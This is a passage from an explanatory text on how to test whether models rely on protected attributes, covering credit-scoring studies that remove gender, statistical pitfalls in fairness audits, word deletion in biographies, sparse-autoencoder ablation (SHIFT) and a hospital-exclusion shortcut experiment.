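| People | 45,222 | 1,000 |
| Columns after one-hot encoding | 96 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fairness score, where higher is fairer | 0.85 | 0.94 |

In the Adult data, the column for being a husband had the most negative score, which makes sense because it nearly identifies men. Weekly working hours increased both bias and accuracy. In the German data, loan duration and credit amount helped accuracy without adding to the bias. Little and colleagues conclude that financial attributes may be more evenly distributed between the sexes in the German data. However, 1,000 applicants from one data set are weak evidence for a claim about credit in general.

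### When removal makes a group worse off

If a group repays better than its other features suggest, a model without the group marker will overestimate the group's risk. This happens to applicants with Z = 1 in the loan example, and three studies of real loans found a similar pattern for women.

*The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) used about 79,000 car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Women made up 27 percent of the borrowers. They missed two payments in a row on 1.3 percent of their loans, compared with 1.8 percent for men. In a logistic regression that included gender, women had about 37 percent lower odds of default than men who were otherwise the same on the model's variables.

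Removing gender left the AUC on the test data at 0.890. Changes in other coefficients partly compensated for its removal, as in the earlier examples of substitution. The coefficient for having a job typical of women went from −0.51 to −0.61, so the retrained model counted such jobs more strongly in a person's favor.

Andreeva and Matuszyk then compared rejection rates among unmarried applicants, since husbands may apply on behalf of married women. With a cutoff that rejected 60 percent of these applicants overall, the results were:

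| | Model with gender | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women rejected | 45% | 54% |
| Men rejected | 71% | 65% |

Removing gender narrowed the difference between the sexes from 26 percentage points to 11, partly because the model rejected more women, who were the better credit risks. A tester who looked only at the gap would miss those rejections and conclude that removing gender had reduced inequality. When Andreeva and Matuszyk also removed the variables correlated with gender, predictive accuracy fell significantly.

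In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used machine-learning models and public data from a global lender to simulate different legal regimes. They found that banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profits. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, the data covered more than 300,000 borrowers. In one simulation, allowing gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 percent while leaving men's constant.

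In the INSEAD Knowledge article *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as creditworthy as a man with five, and most past borrowers are men. A model trained without gender learns mainly from the men, so it rejects everyone with three years of experience, including the creditworthy women.

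The article reports that removing gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times, as measured by positive predictive values. A group's positive predictive value is the share of its approved applicants who repay. If it is higher for women, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. However, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* explains why default rates among approved borrowers can mislead, and positive predictive values have the same problem. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10 percent. If the average risk is 3 percent among approved women and 8 percent among approved men, the values are 97 and 92 percent, even though the standard is the same. The fall in women's rejection rates is therefore easier to interpret than the factor of 2.8.

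Kelley and colleagues traced the effect in machine-learning models to changes in the training procedure. Without gender, the modelers could not build the same additional features, and the procedure selected different ones. *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) quotes an earlier working paper on the study, which found that features relying on gender were on average 19 times as important for women as for men. A tester who overwrites gender without then rerunning the whole data preparation would miss much of this effect.

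Kelley and colleagues also found their machine-learning models less discriminatory than logistic regression. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) cites contrary evidence on race, in which machine learning widened differences in interest rates and benefited White and Asian borrowers more than Black and Hispanic ones. The findings are compatible because they concern different groups and measures. A more flexible learner will not necessarily move every group's results in the same direction.

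*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audits 79,251 personal loans that an American financial-technology company issued in 2019. The auditors first compared profits, reasoning that loans to different groups should earn similar returns if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid too little.

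The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the auditors trained two models on the same features the lender used. The blind model had no information about race or gender, and the aware model did. The blind model slightly overestimated women's risk and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The aware model was well calibrated for every group. The auditors then estimated what would happen if the lender switched from a blind model to an aware one:

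| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about +1.5 points | about 0 |
| Men | about −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black borrowers | about −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | about +1 point | about 0 |

Removing the attributes hurt women and helped Black borrowers, so there is no general rule for whether removal protects a group. Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed these effects, because the two models had almost the same AUC, 0.667 for the aware model and 0.665 for the blind one.

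The auditors examined a reconstruction of the lender's model, but they also found indirect evidence about the real one. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, as we would expect if the lender's scores had the same errors as the blind model's. However, the company inferred race and gender from applicants' names, because American lenders generally cannot collect this information for loans other than mortgages. The auditors cite work suggesting that such estimates can significantly understate racial disparities.

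### Whether lenders should use the attribute

Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. Andreeva and Matuszyk argue that banning the use of gender prevents women from showing that they are better risks. They also argue that the law's preference for individual judgment is inconsistent, because a default probability always comes from other people's records. A model that ignores gender still judges applicants by groups, such as people in the same occupation.

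The case for a ban is that some groupings are unfair to individuals even when they are accurate on average. In the car-loan study, the model rejected 71 percent of unmarried men when it used gender and 65 percent when it did not. Some careful men would lose a loan because other men had defaulted. People who accept this for the sake of accuracy would, to be consistent, also have to accept the higher interest rates for Black borrowers in the audit. Someone who wants to protect disadvantaged groups might support using gender and oppose using race. The disagreement is therefore partly about what anti-discrimination law is for, and more precise measurements will not resolve it.

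Kelley and colleagues recommend allowing firms to collect protected attributes, at minimum to measure discrimination and ideally to reduce it. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley adds that firms collecting such data should take more responsibility for reducing discrimination.

Between a full ban and full use, a lender could use gender during training but leave it out of individual decisions. De Oliveira and Ruiz give these figures from the working paper:

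| Remedy | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model's settings with gender data | −24.56% | −0.11% |
| Removing men from the training data until the sexes balance | −9.43% | −0.06% |
| Adding more copies of women's records | −2.55% | +0.04% |
| Predicting each applicant's gender and using the prediction | −62.08% | +0.01% |

The last remedy works best because it comes closest to using gender itself. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the predictions of gender were up to 91 percent accurate. A lender that objects to using gender on principle has little reason to prefer predicting it, and de Oliveira and Ruiz note that American law prohibits the method.

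A lender can also train many models without the attribute, use the attribute only to compare their results, and choose the accurate model with the smallest gap. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show that a deliberate search can find a much fairer model than choosing at random among equally accurate ones. Their calculations include patterns of approvals and rejections that no practical learner would produce, so a real lender should expect smaller gains. The improvement may also not carry over to new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites a warning that a duty to report improvements on the training data would invite manipulation, or "D-hacking".

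The evidence more clearly supports collecting the attribute for audits than using it in decisions. Without group labels, or estimates of them, a lender cannot calculate any of the group measures in this section.

### Why a changed gap is weaker evidence than a loss of accuracy

If the best model without the suspected feature is less accurate than the original, the original must have relied on the feature. A change in the gap between groups doesn't show this, because models that ignore the feature can have almost any gap.

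For example, linear models of the form aP + L don't use Z, and the gap between the groups' average scores is 1.8a. The most accurate of these models has a = 0.9, and any other value of a raises the squared error by (a − 0.9)². Models with a = 0.8 and a = 1 both have an error only 0.01 above the minimum of 1.19, but their gaps are 1.44 and 1.80.

A tester could easily move between these two models by changing a setting such as the penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the lender's original model is P + L and the retrained model is 0.8P + L. The gap falls by 0.36, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the original model used Z.

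The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in a coefficient there barely affects the loss but changes the gap in direct proportion. In this example, allowing the error to rise by ε lets the gap move by up to 1.8√ε in either direction. Making ε 100 times smaller therefore makes the possible movement in the gap only 10 times smaller.

Trained models show this variation too. Zhang and Chu cite a study by Ganesh and colleagues, which found that randomness in training causes group fairness measures to vary substantially across runs. They also cite work showing that choices in design and evaluation can give the same model very different fairness scores, which would let someone pick a favorable score.

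Comparing many runs makes a changed gap more informative. If removing the suspected feature shifts the average gap far more than placebo runs do, the training procedure normally uses the feature in a way that affects the groups. The lender's own model may still be an exception, which a fixed-model test can check directly. An unchanged gap does not show that the original model did not use the feature, because a near-perfect proxy can preserve the whole gap after retraining.

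### Small groups and searches over many groups

When a tester compares two models on the same applicants, only the people whose decisions changed affect the difference in selection rates. Suppose a group has 100 members and retraining changes eight decisions, six to rejection and two to approval. The selection rate falls by four percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29 percent of the time. With 1,000 members and the same proportions, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. This calculation covers only one pair of models, so the tester still needs repeated runs to account for variation between seeds.

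Measures that depend on defaults are less precise than the size of a group suggests. Andreeva and Matuszyk had 4,241 women in their test data, but only 55 were bad risks. An estimate of how well the model detects bad risks among women is based on those 55 people.

The danger grows when a tester examines many groups. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a tester can define a group by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each attribute. This gives 59,048 possible groups, excluding the case where every attribute is ignored. Even with only 100 separate groups, each with 100 members and a true selection rate of 50 percent, the most extreme observed rate will typically be about 14 points away from 50 percent by chance alone, because each rate has a standard error of five points.

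Such a group can also make retraining look effective. If the tester picks it because its gap is large, then measures the retrained model on new applicants, the gap will mostly disappear even if both models are identical. To avoid this, the tester can choose the groups using one half of the test data and compare both models on the other half. Zhang and Chu also point to a method by Cherian and Candès that treats a fairness audit as multiple hypothesis testing and bounds the disparities in all the groups at once.

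Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a way to search a very large number of groups for unusual attributions. For a group g, they calculate

disparity of feature j = | average attribution of j in g − average attribution of j in all the data |

The search looks for a combination of protected attributes that picks out people with especially high or low attributions for one feature. At each step, it uses linear regressions on the protected attributes to predict who should be in the group. It then adjusts a penalty to keep the group within a chosen size range. The smallest range was 1 to 5 percent of the data and the largest was 20 to 25 percent.

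Chang and colleagues tried the method on four data sets and measured the disparities on cases they had not used in the search. The large disparities persisted in these cases, so they were not just a product of searching many groups. In about half of the comparisons, combining several attributes revealed a larger disparity than any single attribute did.

A large disparity does not by itself show unfair treatment. In income prediction on Folktables, a dataset of US census survey data, Chang and colleagues found a group for which age was on average 225 times as important as in the whole population, as measured by LIME. The ratio is so large mainly because the average for the whole population was only −0.0007. Positive and negative attributions may have canceled out. The group's average of −0.11 is more informative than the ratio. Chang and colleagues also warn that a disparity may arise partly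 because the feature is correlated with the attributes that define the group.

In one example, Chang and colleagues ran a retraining test on a model trained with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The number of prior offenses had an unusually large effect on the model's predictions for a group consisting largely of Native American and Black men, about 9 percent of the training data. The model was about 1 percent less accurate for this group, and its false positive rate was about 1 percent higher. Retraining without prior offenses moderately reduced the disparity but noticeably lowered performance. Training a separate model for the group instead raised its accuracy by 7 percent and cut false positives by 7.5 percent. The feature was useful, but its relationship to reoffending may have differed between the group and everyone else. Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether policing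 practices affected how the data recorded the group's prior offenses or reoffending, which no retraining test could reveal.

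## Removing a feature from text, images or a network's internals

A tester can overwrite Z in the loan example by replacing one column. But suppose the lender also scores each applicant's written explanation of their missed payments. The applicant's sex may show there in a pronoun, a mention of a husband or the choice of words. The tester has to find these traces before removing them, and will probably miss some. Images and the numbers inside a neural network pose the same problem.

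### Deleting gendered words from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which stated the occupation.

They used three kinds of classifier. The simplest was based only on which words appeared. The second averaged the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The third was a neural network that processed the words in order. They trained each kind once on the full text and once after deleting the person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "mr".

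For each occupation, they compared the share of women the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. With the full text, the simplest classifier recognized 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of those it recognized.

Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. Some occupations still had large gaps, though, and the classifiers still tended to do better on whichever sex was more common in an occupation. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only moderately:

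| Classifier | Full text | Gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These correlations measure how consistently the gap follows the share of women. They don't measure the size of the gap, and would stay the same if every gap halved.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a fixed-model test. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gendered words for their counterparts, and ran the original classifiers on the edited text. Between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. This shows that the original classifiers relied on names or gendered words for some people, although the test does not separate the two. Accuracy in the retraining test could not have shown this reliance, because it hardly changed.

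A reconstruction test measured how much gender information was left in the edited biographies. It used biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone would reveal nothing about gender. The simplest classifier predicted gender correctly 65.5 percent of the time and the neural network 68.2 percent, where chance is 50. There were too many words correlated with gender to delete them all.

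The remaining gaps may not all come from gender cues. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may specialize in different things. A classifier that recognizes some specialties better than others would then have a gap even if it ignored all gender cues.

The network's attention weights give some evidence of substitution, however. The network gives each word a weight that determines how much the word contributes to its summary of the biography. After the deletions, it gave more weight to "women" in every occupation, and somewhat more to "wife" and "husband". Attention weights are only a rough guide to reliance, so a better check would have been to delete "women" from the test biographies and query both networks again.

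When given unedited biographies, the retrained network gave "she" much more attention than the original network did, even though the word did not appear in its training data. This is probably because the embeddings came from a separate, much larger body of text, in which "she" and "woman" appear in similar contexts, so a network that learns to use "woman" can also respond to "she". As with an overwritten column, the tester has to make the same change in every text the model later scores, or the deletion could make the model more sensitive to gender.

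### Retraining only part of a language model

Developers now usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text and adapt some of its layers to a new task. The "retrained" model keeps whatever the other layers learned before. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) examined how attributions change depending on which layers are adapted.

Each of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels was rewritten in a male, a female and a nonbinary version. The task was to tell the versions apart. A word like "kitchen" appears equally often in all three, so only the altered words are associated with the correct answer. One data set alters every gendered word, and a harder one alters only the words that refer to the sentence's subject.

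They adapted the language model BERT in four ways, and also trained a small network from scratch:

| Layers trained on the new sentences | Accuracy, all gendered words altered | Accuracy, only subject words altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Final layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, existing embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |
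| Small network, trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Wilming and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of its total attribution that fell on the altered words. On the first data set, the models with new or updated embeddings scored higher than the model with only a new final layer, although all were almost perfectly accurate. The small network, which was trained on no other text, scored higher still. They conclude that BERT's original embeddings contain gender bias, which draws attribution toward irrelevant words.

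Biased embeddings are a plausible explanation, but they can't be the whole explanation. Updating both the embeddings and the attention layers gave lower scores than updating the embeddings without the attention layers, which would be odd if the embeddings were the only problem. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that attribution methods give credit to suppressor variables, which a model can use without being biased. Replacing "kitchen" in the input without retraining the model would show whether the model treats the word as a sign of a woman.

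A retraining test should train the same layers in both models. If the original model has only a newly trained final layer and the retrained model also has newly trained embeddings, their attributions may differ even when no feature has been removed.

### Removing directions inside a network

A tester can also leave the text alone and remove the suspected feature from the network's internal calculations. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of directions:

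x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present in this input, and b is a constant. Training keeps most f values at or near zero, so only a few directions are active at once, and people can often tell what those directions represent. For example, one direction might be active mainly on words about nursing.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such directions in a method called SHIFT, which has four steps:

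1. Estimate how much each direction affects the classifier's performance.
2. Read the texts in which the influential directions are most active, and judge whether each direction is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant directions, which means setting their f values to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

The first two steps resemble the search that Datta and colleagues proposed for intermediate computations with both influence and association, except that here a person judges the association instead of measuring it formally.

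Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on two occupations from *Bias in Bios*. They used a linear probe, a linear classifier whose inputs were activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained the probe only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

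They found 67 influential directions and judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many simply detected gendered pronouns or names. The results were:

| | Matches profession | Matches gender | Correct on male professors and female nurses | Correct on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
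| Probe trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Marks and colleagues report the first two columns. The other two show the effect more clearly and can be calculated from the first two because the four groups are the same size. The original probe was almost always right when gender and profession matched the stereotype and usually wrong when they did not. Ablation cut the accuracy gap between these cases from 75 points to 8, and retraining cut it to 4.

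The second row is a fixed-model test because the probe has not changed. It is good evidence that the original classifier relied on the 55 directions as a group. The third row is a limited retraining test because only the probe is retrained after ablation, not the language model.

The retrained probe could have used any gender information left in the activations, but it relied little on gender. This doesn't prove the information was gone, because profession also predicted every label in the training data, so the probe could do well without gender. A tester could check what remained by training another probe to tell male professors from female professors using the ablated activations.

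Some information about gender could well remain in the error term, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations and which nobody can interpret.

### Whether SHIFT did more than delete words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this test was too easy. Ten of the 55 ablated directions were in the language model's embedding layer, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into numbers before the model takes any context into account. Ablating only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 percent, nearly as high as the 88.5 percent for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 percent, but of the four groups, the group with the lowest accuracy was at 58.5 percent, compared with 72.3 percent when only the ten were ablated.

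An even simpler method is to delete gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and train a new probe on the same two groups. In the post, this gave 93.7 percent accuracy with a probe on an early layer, against 93.1 percent for SHIFT with retraining. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5 percent.

The post shows that removing word-level information is enough for this task, which is weaker than the claim in its title. Ablating the 45 later directions also removed most of the bias. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, reached 90 percent with a single autoencoder of a newer type, placed at the last layer that the original experiment had edited. Information about "she" has to pass through the later layers to reach the probe, so a tester can block it at more than one point. The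 experiment can't show whether SHIFT would work on a bias that no particular word expresses.

Deleting words left clear gaps in the original *Bias in Bios* study but worked well here, because nurses and professors have very different biographies. A probe without pronouns still has plenty of other evidence about profession. The 28 occupations in the original study include pairs such as physician and surgeon, which are much harder to tell apart, so a classifier has more to gain from hints about gender such as "husband" or "mother".

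Less explicit biases are harder to remove by either method. Nobody can list the words to delete if the cue is a writing style or a slightly less favorable tone toward one group. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained to follow human values often appear unbiased on explicit tests but show stereotypes in word-association tasks. They also found that this training made the implicit bias worse. Such a model could pass a test built around explicit words.

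SHIFT might still help in these cases. One commenter on the post accepts that SHIFT may have amounted to word deletion on this task, and sees only very weak evidence that it would work more generally. The commenter suggests comparing SHIFT with word deletion on product reviews, where the aim is to separate the type of product from the reviewer's opinion. The commenter also notes that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, an advantage over word deletion, which requires the tester to know the cue in advance.

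Ablation can also be more selective than deletion. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller ablated directions in a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B. When they chose the directions by their effect on the output, ablation reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognize which demographic groups names are associated with.

**Choosing the training settings.** The influence of gender in these experiments also depended on the model and batch size. When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on male professors and female nurses, the Pythia-70M probe's predictions matched gender 77 percent of the time and profession 72 percent. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 64 and 86 percent. Training Gemma's probe with larger batches reduced its match with gender to below 55 percent. A tester who changed the batch size between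 the original and retrained probes could easily attribute the drop to ablation by mistake.

### Leaving part of a hospital's data out of training

A tester who knows where a cue is in an image can cover it, as ROAR does with pixels. But some cues affect the whole image. Hospitals, for example, stain and scan tissue samples differently, and a network may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

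Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, removed training cases instead. They used microscope images of two kinds of lung cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with samples from many medical centers. For a chosen target hospital, they trained a network under two conditions:

- **Full exclusion:** the training data contain nothing from the target hospital.
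- **Partial exclusion:** the training data contain one kind of cancer from the target hospital but not the other.

They tested both networks on images of both cancers from the target hospital. If the second network has learned to associate the hospital's look with the cancer it saw there, it should misclassify the other cancer more often than the first network does, despite having more data from that hospital. The measure is

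Deceptive Signal = change in the excluded class's error rate − average change in the included classes' error rates

where each change is the error rate under partial exclusion minus the rate under full exclusion. The signal can range from −2 to 2, and a value near 0 means that the two error rates moved about equally.

One of the largest signals came from a network called EfficientNet, trained on data from three hospitals with Asterand as the target. The average error rates over five random seeds were:

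| | Full exclusion | Partial exclusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded class | 0.10 | 0.57 | +0.47 |
| Included class | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.53 |

The signal is 0.47 + 0.53 = 1.00, or 1.01 when computed from the unrounded terms. Excluding the other class gave a signal of only 0.13. Across three networks and five combinations of hospitals, all 30 reported signals were positive, and the excluded class's error rate rose every time.

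Some of the figures are unreliable. A worked example in the paper gives a signal of 1.15 for the same Asterand setup, but the five-run average for the class excluded in that example is 0.13. The paper may have swapped the names of the two cancers. It also reports a signal of 1.15 for the network ResNet, but the error rates printed beside it give about 0.37. Kheiri and colleagues say the signal often exceeds 1, but only two of the 30 averages do, and one of those is the doubtful ResNet figure.

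### Other explanations for the signal

The rise in the excluded class's errors is hard to dismiss, but either a hospital shortcut or the class imbalance created by partial exclusion could have caused it. Kheiri and colleagues kept the images from the other hospitals evenly divided between the two cancers, so adding images of only one cancer from the target hospital makes that cancer more common in training. A network trained on such data will tend to predict that cancer more often, whichever hospital an image comes from.

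To estimate this effect roughly, suppose that three hospitals each supply the same number of images of each cancer. A network trained without the target hospital misclassifies 30 percent of each class there. Adding one class from the target makes that class 1.5 times as common as the other. Assume that the network's log odds are normally distributed with the same spread for both classes, and that training shifts them by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 toward the more common class. The error rates then become about 45 percent for the excluded class and 18 percent for the included one. This gives a signal of about 0.26, even though the network has learned nothing about the hospital.

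Nine of the 30 reported signals are 0.35 or lower, so class balance could explain much of them. It is a less convincing explanation for the signals near 1.

The training set is also larger under partial exclusion, and the extra images show what one cancer looks like with the target hospital's stain and scanner. The model can legitimately learn this, but the formula subtracts the included class's change in error rate, so any improvement in that class raises the signal. If the included class's error rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the excluded class's stayed at 0.5, the signal would be 0.4 even though neither class's error rate rose. Reporting the two changes separately, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

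A placebo run could separate these explanations. The tester would add the same number of images of the same cancer from a different hospital, which changes the class balance and the size of the training set in the same way. If errors on the excluded class rise as much as before, the look of the target hospital's images is not the reason. The tester could also drop some images of the included cancer from the other hospitals to keep the two classes equally common.

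Even a well-controlled version of this experiment would not show that a hospital's existing model uses the shortcut, because the experiment itself creates the shortcut. Under partial exclusion, every training image from the target hospital has the same label, so the look of that hospital's images perfectly predicts which cancer they show. A model trained on equal numbers of both cancers from every hospital would be much less likely to learn the shortcut. The signal is better evidence of how readily a network learns such a shortcut when the training data contain one.

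It is useful to know whether a network relies on a proxy feature, because real medical data often contain one. If one hospital sends mostly severe cases and another mostly mild ones, a network could learn to recognize the hospital and still appear accurate until it has to assess a mild case from the first hospital.

### Which question each design answers

| Design | What the tester changes or removes | What may remain | Question |
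|---|---|---|---|
| Swap words, query the original | Gendered words in the test text | Other signs of gender | Does this model rely on those words? |
| Delete words, retrain | Gendered words in all the text | Other signs of gender | Does a model trained without those words still treat the groups differently? |
| Ablate directions, keep the probe | Chosen directions in the network | Gender information in other directions or the error term | Does this classifier rely on those directions? |
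| Ablate directions, retrain the probe | The same directions | The same information | Can a new probe do the task without them? |
| Exclude one class from one hospital | Training images | The hospital's look, now tied to one class | Does training pick up a shortcut when the data contain one? |

Only the first and third designs test the original model. A lender that scores written explanations could start with the first, which needs no access to the model's internals. It could swap "my husband" for "my wife" in a sample of explanations and see how many scores change.

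The designs also differ in what the tester has to know beforehand. Swapping or deleting words requires a list of them, and the hospital test requires a record of where each image came from, which Kheiri and colleagues note is often missing or unreliable. SHIFT needs neither, so it is the best of these options for a lender that doesn't yet know what to suspect. But it requires a sparse autoencoder for the lender's model and a person who can read the texts that activate a direction and recognize a sign of gender or race.
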